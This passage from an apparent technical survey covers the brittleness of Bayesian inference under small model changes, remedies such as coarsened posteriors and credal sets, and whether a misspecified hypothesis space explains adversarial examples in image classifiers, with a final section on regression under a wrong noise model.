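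Wallstrom and Higdon argue that nobody would know where to put such gaps before seeing the data, and that afterwards everyone would attribute the exact positions of the points to chance. They conclude that the set of neighbouring models is too large, because for every possible data set it contains a model adapted to that data set in advance. They object similarly to the theorem on moments. In their version of its worst case, under most values of θ all observations are identical, so any two different observations rule those values out. The posterior mean can then exceed 0.99 even when a million observations are all below 0.1.

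Owhadi and colleagues reply that worst priors always depend on the data in Bayesian sensitivity analysis, because the method fixes the data and then looks for the lowest and highest posterior values that a class of priors allows. Anyone who rejects their worst priors for depending on the data would have to reject the whole method.

This reply defends the theorems as results about sensitivity analysis, but it doesn't show that a model chosen in advance is likely to mislead. Suppose an analyst chose model b, with its gap at 1/2, before making the observation. If θ is 1/2, the probability that the observation lands in the gap is about 7.5 × 10⁻⁷. If it lands anywhere else, models a and b give almost the same posterior. Owhadi and colleagues themselves say that worst-case bounds are not the only measure of robustness.

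### Data that the model makes nearly impossible

The worst-case models also look unrealistic because they give the observed data almost no probability under most values of θ. Owhadi and colleagues answer that these models mark directions in which conditioning on data is unstable, rather than being "isolated pathologies", and that more data add more such directions. Their evidence is the earlier example, in which a factor of two in either direction raised the highest posterior value from 0.5 to 0.8 even though no hypothesis made the data nearly impossible.

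In an online discussion with Owhadi and colleagues, Christian Hennig suggested admitting only smooth or single-peaked densities, which would exclude sudden drops. A limit on slope would exclude model b. If no density may rise or fall by more than 10 per unit of x near the middle of the interval, then at θ = 1/2 a gap that reaches zero removes at least 0.056 of the probability, so the new model differs from model a by far more than a millionth. The reply to Hennig concerned random data, where gaps play no part, and left open how far smoothness would help when the data are fixed.

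### Total variation and Kullback–Leibler divergence

Another objection is that total variation distance is the wrong measure of closeness, since Bayes' rule depends on ratios of probabilities. Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio, seems a natural replacement.

It helps less than one might expect. The gap in model b divides the density by 10⁹ but doesn't reduce it to zero, which would make the divergence from model a to model b infinite. At θ = 1/2 the gap covers 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ of the probability, and the logarithm of 10⁹ is about 21, so the divergence is only about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. A commenter in the forum thread *Comments on “When Bayesian Inference Shatters”?* guessed that one can make a gap deep enough to control the posterior and then narrow enough to keep the divergence small.

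Kullback–Leibler divergence is more useful for comparing two priors on θ with the model held fixed. Owhadi and Scovel (2014), in *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference*, cite a result that, for any finite number of observations, an error in the prior has little effect on posterior values if it is small enough in this divergence. However, Gustafson and Wasserman found that the rate at which a posterior value responds to an infinitesimal change in the prior can grow without limit as data accumulate, so an error that is harmless with 100 observations may matter with a million.

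### Random data instead of fixed data

When the data are fixed, someone can look for the worst model after seeing them. Owhadi and Scovel prevent this by drawing the data at random. Each data set leads to its own posterior, so a prior produces a distribution of posteriors, and they study how that distribution changes with the prior. Inference is *qualitatively robust* if, for any tolerance, sufficiently similar priors give distributions of posteriors within that tolerance of each other once the sample is large enough.

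A different weakness is that two priors can be arbitrarily close and still give posteriors that settle on different values. For a posterior to converge to the true value θ*, the prior must give positive probability to every neighbourhood of θ*, but any positive amount will do. Suppose one prior puts all its probability on a wrong value, θ, while another puts 1 − α there and spreads the remaining α over values that include θ* and its neighbourhood. The total variation distance between these priors is at most α, which can be as small as we like. But the first posterior stays at θ however much data we collect, while the second converges to θ*.

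Owhadi and Scovel stress that this result needs no misspecification, since the model class contains the truth. Still, the first prior rules the truth out, so in practice it behaves like a model that lacks it. Hennig objected that Bayesians would simply avoid such priors because "they look silly". The answer he received depends on the case:

- If the parameter space is bounded and the model well-specified, a prior that covers every possible value is qualitatively robust, so here the objection succeeds.
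- If the parameter space is unbounded, no prior is robust. Every prior gives some distant region very little probability, and removing that little changes the outcome completely if the truth lies there.
- If the model is misspecified, a smooth prior that covers the whole class can still fail.

Even in the bounded case, adding parameters makes robustness harder to achieve. Suppose we want posteriors to move by no more than 0.05. For one parameter between 0 and 1, a bound by Owhadi and Scovel implies that the prior must change by less than 1/6. For ten such parameters, with distance measured by the largest difference in any one of them, it must change by less than about one 60-millionth. The best one can do is spread the prior as evenly as possible.

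### Misspecification and a prior of weight ε

The argument for the misspecified case is short. Let ν be the distribution that generates the data, and suppose it lies at a distance τ from every distribution that the prior π allows. Let π₁ be a prior concentrated around ν, and mix in a little of it:

π′ = (1 − ε)π + επ₁.

The total variation distance between π and π′ is at most ε. As data accumulate, the posterior from π′ converges to ν, while the posterior from π stays at least τ away from ν. The distance between the two limits therefore depends on how badly misspecified the original model is, and making ε smaller does not reduce it.

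A coin example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose the model allows a probability of heads of either 0.4 or 0.5, with equal prior probability, and the true value is 0.6. The original posterior concentrates on 0.5. If the prior is changed to give 0.6 a probability of one in a million, each toss adds on average about 0.02 to the log odds of 0.6 against 0.5, so the two are about equally probable after roughly 650 tosses. After 2,000 tosses, 0.6 nearly always has almost all the posterior probability.

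The two posteriors differ because the model is misspecified. If π already gave positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, both posteriors would converge to it and the extra ε would only speed up convergence. Owhadi and Scovel present this mechanism as suggesting that misspecification destroys robustness, but they do not prove a general theorem. The perturbed prior is also the better of the two. An analyst using π cannot recover a hypothesis that π excludes, but could repair the model by adding a tiny amount of probability in the right place, if they knew where that was.

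Requiring the priors to be close in Kullback–Leibler divergence only partly prevents this. The divergence from π to π′ is −ln(1 − ε), or about 0.01 when ε = 0.01, so the priors are close by this measure even though their limits differ. The divergence from π′ to π is infinite. However, if the model is well-specified and π covers the truth, a finite divergence from π to π′ guarantees that π′ covers it too, which is why Owhadi and Scovel obtain robustness in that case.

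These results matter most when a computer approximates the posterior and then uses it as the prior for the next step, as a climate model might. The usual approximation method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, represents the posterior by random samples, and proofs that it converges generally use total variation at best. An error that is small in total variation could still erase the little probability near the truth. This is the closest the brittleness results come to an effect of computation, though the error comes from approximating a posterior rather than searching for a minimum.

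### Coarser data and coarser models

One remedy is to measure less finely. David Rohde, in the same discussion as Hennig, proposed dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into two halves and counting how many observations fall in each. Owhadi and colleagues agreed that a coarse enough division restores robustness. Making an observation nearly impossible would then require removing the probability of a whole half from the model, which is a large change in total variation. Theorem 1 implies that collecting more data without coarsening the measurements does not restore robustness.

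Restoring robustness this way gives up some of the convergence to the truth. Suppose we want to estimate the mean of a distribution on the range from 0 to 1, and know only that a share p of it lies in the upper half. The mean could be anything from p/2 to (1 + p)/2, a range that stays 0.5 wide however many observations arrive. With 100 equal intervals it would shrink to 0.01, but narrower gaps become possible again at that resolution. Owhadi and colleagues suggest that the same applies to models, and that simple ones may be safer than sophisticated ones when information is limited.

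### The coarsened posterior

Small errors add up over a large sample even when the data are coarse. *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) shows this with coin tosses, which are about as coarse as data can be. An experimenter gives prior probability 1/2 to the coin being fair and 1/2 to it having an unknown bias. The coin is fair, but recording errors make 51% of the results heads. As the number of tosses grows, the ordinary posterior probability that the coin is biased approaches 1.

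Miller and Dunson's solution is to change what the analyst conditions on. Let x be the observed data and X the ideal data that the model would have produced without corruption. Ordinary Bayesian inference assumes X = x. The *coarsened posterior* assumes only that the two are close:

Π(dθ | dₙ(X, x) < R) ∝ Π(dθ) · P(dₙ(X, x) < R | θ).

Here Π(dθ) is the prior, dₙ measures the discrepancy between the two data sets, and R is the permitted discrepancy, which may have its own prior. A parameter value gets more weight if it often generates data resembling the observations, even if it rarely generates those exact observations.

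In the coin example, the discrepancy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and ideal shares of heads and tails. Suppose the experimenter expects corruption to shift the share of heads by about t = 0.02. Miller and Dunson give R an exponential distribution with mean 2t², and set A = 1/(2t²) = 1,250. The coarsened posterior is then almost the same as the ordinary formula with n replaced by

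m = 1/(1/n + 1/A).

However many tosses there are, they count for no more than 1,250. The formulas give these posterior probabilities that the coin is fair:

| Share of heads | Tosses | Ordinary posterior | Coarsened posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 0.51 | 10,000 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 0.51 | 100,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.96 |
| 0.56 | 100,000 | practically 0 | 0.004 |

The coarsened posterior tolerates the expected error and still detects one three times as large.

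The method also helps with richer models. Miller and Dunson generated data from two skewed groups and fitted a mixture of normal distributions with an unknown number of components. As the sample grew, the ordinary posterior favoured more and more components, because it takes several symmetric distributions to approximate a skewed one closely. The coarsened posterior came to favour two components, which matched the number of groups.

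Coarsening can also prevent model b's wrong answer. If we condition on the ideal observation lying within 0.1 of 1/2, instead of within a ten-millionth, the event has a probability of about 0.15 at θ = 1/2. A gap one millionth wide changes that probability by less than a millionth, so models a and b give nearly the same posterior. But this requires calculating the probability of the wider event. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) also explains that when dₙ estimates Kullback–Leibler divergence and R is exponential, a common shortcut is to raise the ordinary likelihood to a power below one. The shortcut uses only the density at the observed points, including any gaps there. In the coin example the power is m/n. With that choice and a single observation, the power is 0.9992, which would leave model b's wrong answer almost unchanged.

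The main drawback is less certainty, because the coarsened posterior never narrows to a single value and is wider than necessary if the data are cleaner than expected. The analyst must also choose the tolerance. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (Lai et al., 2026) points out that this choice can require dozens of Markov chain Monte Carlo runs, that the method has no formal guarantee of correctness, and that it can fail in simple situations.

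### Checking the model against simulated data

An analyst can also keep the ordinary posterior and test the fitted model. A *posterior predictive check* simulates data sets from the fitted model and compares them with the real one, using statistics related to the quantity of interest. Owhadi and colleagues mention these checks as a possible way to step outside the strictly Bayesian framework, and note that successful uses of Bayesian inference often seem to involve some outside feedback on accuracy.

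This kind of check would expose model b. After the observation at 1/2, the model's posterior predicts values close to 1, and only about one in a thousand simulated observations would be as low as 1/2. An analyst can therefore act on the complaint that worst-case models look unrealistic, rejecting this one without knowing where its gap is.

Checks are weaker against errors that do not show up in the sample. Most samples of 1,000 from the earlier heavy-tailed mixture contain no six-sigma event, and data simulated from the fitted normal distribution would almost never contain one either. A check that compares the number of such events in the real and simulated data would therefore usually pass, even though the model badly understates their probability. When a check does fail, the analyst still has to find a better model.

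### Sets of priors

An analyst can replace the single prior with a *credal set*, a closed and convex set of probability distributions, and report the range of conclusions it allows. The brittleness theorems are also about sets of priors, and they show that the range is too wide to be useful if the distributions in the set are badly chosen.

Caprio, Papagiannouli and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Predictive Uncertainty and Double Descent in Contaminated Bayesian Random Features*, use contamination sets, which contain every mixture (1 − η)P + ηS of a baseline distribution P with any distribution S. If an event is neither impossible nor certain and has probability p under P, its probability under a mixture can be anything from (1 − η)p to (1 − η)p + η. No mixture can therefore reduce the probability of the data below 1 − η times its baseline value, which rules out deep gaps. A tall spike in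 S at the observed data could still raise that probability enormously, but Caprio and colleagues bound the height of spikes in their densities.

Caprio and colleagues apply these sets to random feature models, which are neural networks with one hidden layer whose weights stay at their random starting values, so training adjusts only the output weights. The usual Bayesian version has a normal prior and normal noise, and they allow a share ε of contamination in the prior and η in the noise model. To obtain coverage of at least 1 − α under every distribution in the set, they widen the ordinary prediction interval to level (1 − α)/(1 − η), capped at 1. For 90% coverage with η = 0.05, this means a 94.7% interval, which extends 1.94 standard deviations either side of the prediction instead of 1.64.

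Caprio and colleagues describe this as an outer approximation, meaning that it is wide enough, but they prove a bound in the opposite direction. They show that the lowest predictive density in the set is *at most* 1 − η times the ordinary one, so the worst-case coverage of the corrected interval is at most 90%, whereas a guarantee would require a lower bound.

In their experiments, they corrupted a growing share of the training labels with large errors. Error on new data peaked when the number of random features was close to the number of training examples, and corruption raised this peak without moving it. The experiments measured errors and variances, so they do not show how often the intervals contain the true outcome.

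Even if the correction works as intended, it can make the interval too wide to be useful. With η = 0.05, it raises a requested coverage of 95% to a level of 0.95/0.95 = 1, and the interval becomes the entire real line.

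## Whether a limited hypothesis space explains adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong, typically a photograph with changes too small to notice. Even very accurate neural networks misclassify some slightly altered version of most ordinary images. Adversarial examples look a little like Bayesian brittleness, in which a tiny change to a model can reverse a conclusion, and Owhadi has suggested that the two are related. If they are, misspecification might explain adversarial examples, since model b was only very slightly misspecified and still gave a badly wrong answer.

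### The claim in *Kernel Flows*

Owhadi and Yoo (2018), in *Kernel Flows*, make the suggestion while presenting a method for choosing a *kernel*. A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are, and a learner can use it to predict the label of a new input from the labels of similar training inputs. Owhadi and Yoo's premise is that a kernel is good if throwing away half the data hardly changes the fitted function. Let u be the function that the kernel fits to a batch of points and v the function that it fits to a random half of them. The score is

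ρ = ‖u − v‖² / ‖u‖²,

where ‖·‖ is a measure of a function's size that depends on the kernel. The score lies between 0 and 1, and the method adjusts the kernel by gradient descent to make it smaller.

For example, suppose a batch has two points, each with similarity 1 to itself and k to the other. If both labels are 1, dropping one point gives ρ = (1 − k)/2, which falls as the points become more similar. If the labels are 1 and −1, then ρ = (1 + k)/2, which falls as they become less similar. Training lowers ρ, so it pulls points of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the trained kernel misclassified only about 1.5% of the test images with one labelled example of each digit for comparison.

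A low ρ doesn't guarantee good predictions, however. If a function w fits the training data exactly, the kernel K(x, x′) = w(x)w(x′) has ρ = 0, however badly w behaves away from the training points. Owhadi and Yoo saw this kind of failure when they trained on 600 images of twos and fours. The method worked with small steps, but with very large steps the test error rose towards 50% even as ρ fell, and the images collapsed towards two pictures, a four and a blur.

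Owhadi and Yoo connect this collapse with brittleness. They think such instabilities "may be unavoidable if the inference space is too large", and that further constraints on the kernels could reduce them. They also write that earlier work on inference in high-dimensional spaces predicted the brittleness of deep learning, citing a 2013 conference talk about a software package for the prediction. Elsewhere they mention adversarial examples and cite *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy and colleagues, which introduced the phenomenon, alongside *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*. They don't derive one kind of brittleness from the other in either place, and they don't attack a classifier to test the idea.

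The link is therefore a conjecture, and Owhadi and Yoo worry that the hypothesis space is too *large*, not too limited. Their failed run is also weak evidence for this, because the successful run used the same data and the same space of kernels, so a good kernel was available but training with large steps didn't find it.

### Noise terms and shifted test sets

Owhadi and Yoo removed another instability by adding a noise term. They applied the method to 100 points on two intertwined spirals, one for each class. Points of the same class gradually merged, but late in training some shot out of their group. When Owhadi and Yoo slightly increased each point's similarity to itself, which amounts to assuming a little measurement noise, the instability disappeared, even with much larger steps.

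Fitting a function requires inverting the matrix of similarities, and the inversion is sensitive to small discrepancies when two points nearly coincide. For points 10⁻⁴ apart, the kernel value k in this experiment satisfies 1 − k = 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, so the inversion can magnify a discrepancy between the two points by a factor of 4 × 10⁸. The noise term, e⁻⁹ or about 0.00012, limits this factor to about 8,000. Noise also reduced brittleness in the Bayesian results, but only by making the data less informative.

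A follow-up, *Deep regularization and direct training of the inner layers of Neural Networks* (Yoo and Owhadi, 2020), adds a related score to ordinary neural network training. The score measures how well a kernel built from the outputs of the network's inner layers predicts all the labels in a batch from a random half of them. The paper compares this method with dropout, which is commonly used and switches off random parts of the network during training, and tests both on new collections of similar images. It uses digits from MNIST and a resampled version of its test set, and photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and a later test set for the same classes.

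| Images and training method | Error on the original test set | Error on the new test set | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, dropout | 0.315% | 0.429% | 0.114 |
| Digits, kernel score | 0.281% | 0.343% | 0.062 |
| Photographs, dropout | 4.43% | 10.50% | 6.07 |
| Photographs, dropout and kernel score | 4.22% | 10.30% | 6.08 |

On digits, the kernel score nearly halved the increase in error caused by the shift. On photographs, it lowered error with and without the shift by about the same amount, so the networks became more accurate but no less sensitive to the shift. Neither comparison involves an adversary, so the results aren't evidence for or against brittleness as an explanation of adversarial examples.

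### What a transfer of the theorems would need

Anyone who wants to derive adversarial examples from the brittleness theorems has to deal with several differences:

- Theorem 1 changes the prior and model and keeps the data fixed. An attacker changes the test input and leaves the classifier alone.
- The conclusion moves because the analyst recalculates the posterior under the changed model. An attacker doesn't retrain anything.
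- According to the theorem, *some* neighbouring model gives an extreme answer. Adversarial examples occur in the particular networks that people happen to train.
- The theorem concerns averages over a posterior, whereas ordinary training returns a single function.

Part of the theorem does apply to classification. A label alone, like a coin toss, is too probable to meet the theorem's condition, but a finely measured image together with its label is very improbable. Gaps like the one in model b, placed around the training images, could therefore make the posterior favour a few chosen classifiers, so a Bayesian classifier can be brittle in this sense. But showing that the calculation could have produced a different classifier doesn't show that the one it did produce will change its answer when someone alters an image.

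Treating a change of input as a change of model does not bridge the gap. Classifying x + η with a function f is the same as classifying x with the shifted function g(x) = f(x + η). Suppose an attacker can fool f at almost every x by choosing a suitable η for each. If g includes all these shifts, it disagrees with f almost everywhere, so it is not a small change in total variation. If g includes the shift at only one test input, the change is small, but the wrong answer at that input comes directly from the inserted shift and not from Bayes' rule.

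None of this rules out a connection, but it means the case for misspecification has to rest on evidence about classifiers. One natural test is whether adversarial examples disappear when the hypothesis space contains a perfect classifier.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, ran an experiment of this kind. Their data are random points in 500 dimensions, half on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier must tell which sphere a point is on, and there is no noise.

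One of their models, the quadratic network, calculates

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1,

where z is a rotated copy of the input, and predicts the outer sphere when the result is positive. It is right about every point exactly when each αᵢ lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. With the 1,000 hidden units that Gilmer and colleagues used, the class contains many perfect classifiers, so it isn't misspecified.

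When they trained this network on 50 million fresh points, it reached a perfect solution. When they limited the training set to a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random test points, but most of its 500 coefficients were outside the permitted range (the paper gives the number as 325 in one place and 394 in another). Adversarial examples therefore existed, even though random testing would almost never find one.

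A classifier can be very accurate even when most of its coefficients are wrong. Suppose half the coefficients are 0.4 and half are 1.2, so that all 500 are wrong. On the inner sphere the squares zᵢ² add up to 1, and for a typical point each half contributes about 0.5. The weighted sum is then close to 0.8, which is below 1, so the point is classified correctly. An error occurs only if the squares with coefficient 1.2 make up at least 75% of the unweighted sum, and for a random point the probability of this is about 10⁻¹⁷. But an attacker who starts from a typical point can reach such an error by moving only 0.26, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart.

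Gilmer and colleagues also started the quadratic network at a perfect solution and continued training. After 1,000 steps it had adversarial examples again, which a bad starting point can't explain. The average loss was still improving, because training rewards confidence on typical points, but the worst-case loss rose rapidly. In Bottou and Bousquet's terms, the approximation error is zero. More data solved the problem, which suggests estimation error. The training objective also contributes, since it doesn't directly measure whether every point is on the correct side of the boundary.

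The experiment resembles a case of underspecification, because a million examples leave many settings of the coefficients almost equally good. But the solutions in Example B differed only after a shift in the data, while these differ on the original distribution, at points too rare for a test set to include.

A limited hypothesis space can also produce adversarial examples. If a quadratic network has fewer than 500 hidden units, at least one coefficient must be zero, so the network always misclassifies some points on the outer sphere in the direction it ignores. Gilmer and colleagues estimate that in 2,000 dimensions, a classifier can ignore 62% of the input and still have an error rate of 10⁻¹⁴. Misspecification is therefore enough to cause adversarial examples on this task, but it isn't necessary.

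### How close the nearest error must be

A more conventional network with two hidden layers also made no errors on 20 million random points after training on 50 million, but an attack that stayed on the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. It is unclear whether such a network can separate the spheres perfectly, so this result alone can't rule out misspecification.

Gilmer and colleagues prove that errors must be close to typical points whatever the model. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. Even if all the errors sit together in one cap around a pole, the cap has to reach almost to the equator to cover 1% of the surface, so it comes close to most other points. For an error rate μ in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

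Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With n = 500, this is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.21 for an error rate of one in a million. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000 therefore only doubles the distance.

They compared this limit with 60 trained networks, covering three architectures, five training set sizes and four random starts for each combination. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters behaved much like the quadratic network. The errors on this task are therefore about as far away as they could be, but this does not explain why the networks make any errors.

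Real images are different. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network they trained had an error rate of 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average. The geometry of the data would allow a much more robust classifier than the one training produced, so something else must explain why the errors are so close.

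### Features that predict well but break easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) attributes the vulnerability to patterns in the data that are genuinely predictive but easy to disturb. The paper defines a feature as a function f that maps an input to a number, and codes the two classes as y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is *robustly* useful if this average stays positive when an adversary may change each input within a permitted range. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training favours both kinds because both reduce training error.

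**Example C.** A small calculation shows how this can happen without either of the two main explanations. Let y be 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y in 90% of cases and −y in the rest. Another 400 features each equal 0.1y plus independent normal noise with standard deviation 1. The true log odds that y = 1 are

2.2x₀ + 0.2(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₄₀₀),

where x₀ is the first feature and 2.2 is ln 9, rounded. Logistic regression, which models the log odds as a weighted sum of the inputs, can represent this exactly. Its training loss is bowl-shaped, so with enough data every seed leads to almost the same weights.

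The resulting classifier is right in 98.8% of cases. If an attacker moves each of the 400 weak features by 0.2 against the true label, accuracy falls to 6.7%. Each change is only a fifth of the standard deviation of the feature's noise, but the changes add up. A classifier that used only the first feature would score 90% before and after the attack. It belongs to the same hypothesis space, but training doesn't produce it, because it is less accurate on unaltered data.

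Example C is well-specified and has no optimisation sensitivity. The training distribution picks out one solution, so it is not underspecified either. It is closer to what D'Amour and colleagues call structural failure, like the network that relied on ink marks. The difference is that nothing is wrong with the weak features in Example C until someone tampers with them.

Ilyas and colleagues tested their account on CIFAR-10. They first produced a robust network by *adversarial training*, which means training on the worst permitted alteration of each image. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until it produced almost the same activations in the robust network's last hidden layer. The adjusted image carried the features that the robust network used. Its other features came from the unrelated image and had no connection with the training image's label. Ordinary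 training on the adjusted images produced a network that was accurate and fairly robust on the original test images. When they used an ordinary network to make the adjusted images instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

Standard networks trained by a standard method became much more robust when only the data changed. The hypothesis space therefore did contain more robust classifiers, which is evidence against the view that its limits explain adversarial examples.

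In another experiment, Ilyas et al. (2019) altered each image slightly so that an ordinary network mistook it for another class, and then labelled it with that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", for example. A new network trained on these images nevertheless classified the original, correctly labelled test images with good accuracy. The alterations must therefore have contained information that helps to identify real cats. If they had only exploited quirks of the first network, the second would have learned nothing useful from them.

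### Attacks that transfer between networks

An alteration designed to fool one network often fools separately trained networks as well. This is hard to reconcile with optimisation sensitivity. If adversarial examples were accidents of the starting weights or data order, a new seed should produce a network with different weaknesses, and attacks made for the old network should mostly fail. Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer by arguing that separately trained networks learn similar non-robust features from the same data. Their rebuilt data sets fit this explanation, since they gave the same results with architectures other than the one used to build them. In Example C the transfer is complete, because every run ends with almost the same weights.

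However, transfer doesn't show that the networks share a misspecified hypothesis space. Separate runs can share an error even when that space contains a perfect solution, as in Example B with small starting weights. Seeds may still affect which attacks transfer and how well.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the conclusion of Ilyas and colleagues but grants that their account explains why adversarial examples exist and transfer. Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes may contribute. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't use predictive features. A new network can't learn to classify real images from these examples.

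### The law of robustness

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) makes the best theoretical case that the size of the hypothesis space explains adversarial examples. It measures robustness by a function's *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in input that caused it. A function with a small Lipschitz constant can't change its output abruptly.

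Fitting n data points generally takes about n parameters. Bubeck and Sellke show that fitting them *smoothly* takes about nd, where d is the dimension of the inputs. Their theorem has three main assumptions:

- the function depends smoothly on its p parameters, whose size is at most polynomial in n and d;
- the inputs satisfy *isoperimetry*, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is close to its average for nearly all inputs, as happens on high-dimensional spheres (mixtures of such distributions also qualify);
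- the labels contain noise, with average variance σ² > 0.

Then, with high probability, every function f in the class whose average squared error on the training data is at most σ² − ε has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

(ε/σ)√(nd/p),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The main idea of the proof is to bound the probability that one function with Lipschitz constant L fits n random labels, each either 1 or −1. Isoperimetry prevents the function from being near 1 on a large share of inputs and near −1 on another large share, so the probability that it fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). Among N such functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most N times as large. A class with p parameters behaves roughly like a finite collection with log N ≈ p, so a fit is very unlikely unless p is at least nd/L², which means L must be at least √(nd/p).

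For instance, with 60,000 training points in 100 dimensions, a class with 60,000 parameters can fit the labels, but only with a Lipschitz constant of order 10. Reducing the constant to order 1 requires about 6 million parameters. A suitable class can do it with that many by placing a smooth bump at each training point, using 100 numbers for the bump's position and one for its height.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments by Madry and colleagues, who trained robust networks of different sizes on MNIST. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. If the images effectively vary in 15 to 150 dimensions, the law predicts that a robust network needs 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, whereas robust networks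 at the time had 100 million to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison "highly speculative" because it relies on guesses about the effective dimension and the noise.

A network that is too small by this law is not necessarily misspecified, though. Suppose the true relationship is a gently sloping linear function of 100 inputs and the labels are noisy. The class of linear functions has only 101 parameters and contains the true function. With many more than 101 data points, it can't fit the noise, but it doesn't need to. The law applies only to functions that fit the training data more closely than the true function does. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training when the error reaches the noise level could avoid the need for a large model, and they cite experiments that support this.

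The law is also only a lower bound. It implies that a small network can't fit noisy data smoothly, but it doesn't guarantee that a large network will. And it doesn't cover the two spheres, where the labels have no noise.

Later papers disagree about how many parameters are necessary. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) suggests that without assuming isoperimetry, a number proportional to n may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports a lower bound from the same line of work, proportional to n^(1/d), for general distributions on a bounded region. Extra parameters can't reduce this bound because it doesn't involve p, but it grows slowly. For 60,000 points in ten dimensions, n^(1/d) is about 3. *Does Order Matter* also mentions an extension from squared error to a family of losses that includes the common classification losses.

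*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the original law to a wider range of input distributions, to functions with several outputs, and to data points that depend on one another, but the results still concern fits below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke left open how fitting the training data smoothly relates to accuracy under attack on new data, and *Does Order Matter* studies that connection.

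### An idealised Bayesian classifier

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, reach a result that seems to point in the opposite direction from the brittleness theorems. They describe a Bayesian neural network, which averages the predictions of many networks in proportion to their posterior probabilities, and prove that it has no adversarial examples under two conditions:

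- its predictions don't change under any transformation that leaves the correct label unchanged, such as a small shift of an image;
- it is uncertain about every input that is far from the training data and from all such transformations of the data.

The proof divides the possible inputs into two groups. The network is confident and correct on inputs close to a training point or a transformed copy of one, and because its output is continuous, a small enough change can't reverse the prediction. The proof assumes the network is uncertain about all other inputs. Gal and Smith count an input as adversarial only if the network classifies it confidently, so none of these can be adversarial.

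Much of the conclusion is therefore built into the uncertainty condition, and Gal and Smith stress that they haven't proved that such a network exists. The condition on transformations is more informative because it requires a *smaller* hypothesis space. On the two spheres, the correct label doesn't change under rotation. A quadratic network that respects this has the same coefficient α in every direction, so it has one number to learn instead of 500. Any α between 0.59 and 1 classifies both spheres perfectly, while any other value misclassifies a whole sphere, which an ordinary test would reveal. Gal and Smith note that a single training point from each sphere is then enough. This fits Owhadi and Yoo's suggestion that more constraints can help, provided the constraints are true of the data.

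Gal and Smith also tested the idea on artificial images of the digits 0, 1 and 4. They compared an ordinary network with a Bayesian one whose posterior they approximated using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but slow sampling method. At the smaller of two attack sizes, the attack changed the Bayesian network's label in 14% of cases, barely more than the 10% for random noise of the same size. It changed the ordinary network's label in 52% of cases, compared with 3% for noise. At twice the size, the attack's success rate against the Bayesian network rose to 32%.

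This doesn't contradict the brittleness theorems, because Gal and Smith attacked the inputs and left the prior and model alone.

The protection also depends on how accurate the approximation to the posterior is. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is too slow for large data sets, so Gal and Smith also used dropout, which is faster. The dropout approximation left "holes", regions far from the training data where the network is confident when it should be uncertain. Gal and Smith designed a new attack that searches for these holes.

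## Bayesian regression and neural networks with the wrong noise model

Bayesian averaging, which Gal and Smith's idealised classifier relies on, can give poor predictions when the model describes the noise incorrectly. The coin-toss data in the first section come from a series of regression experiments that measure how bad these predictions can get.

### Half the points without noise

In the main experiment, Grünwald and van Ommen give every data point 50 inputs, which are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Only the first four affect the outcome:

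y = 0.1(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + noise.

In the well-specified version, the noise has variance 1/40 at every point. In the misspecified version, a fair coin is flipped for each point. On heads, y and all the inputs are exactly 0. On tails, the inputs vary as before and the noise has variance 1/20. The average noise variance is therefore 1/40 in both versions.

The analyst averages over 51 linear models. Model p uses the first p inputs and assumes that the noise has the same unknown variance everywhere. The prior probability of model p is proportional to 1/((p + 2)(log(p + 2))²), which favours small models without excluding large ones. In both versions, the best member of the class is model 4 with the true coefficients and a variance of 1/40. Its regression function is the true one, so it has the lowest possible squared error, and its variance equals the average of that error. The posterior has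 an exact formula, so a failed search can't explain the results.

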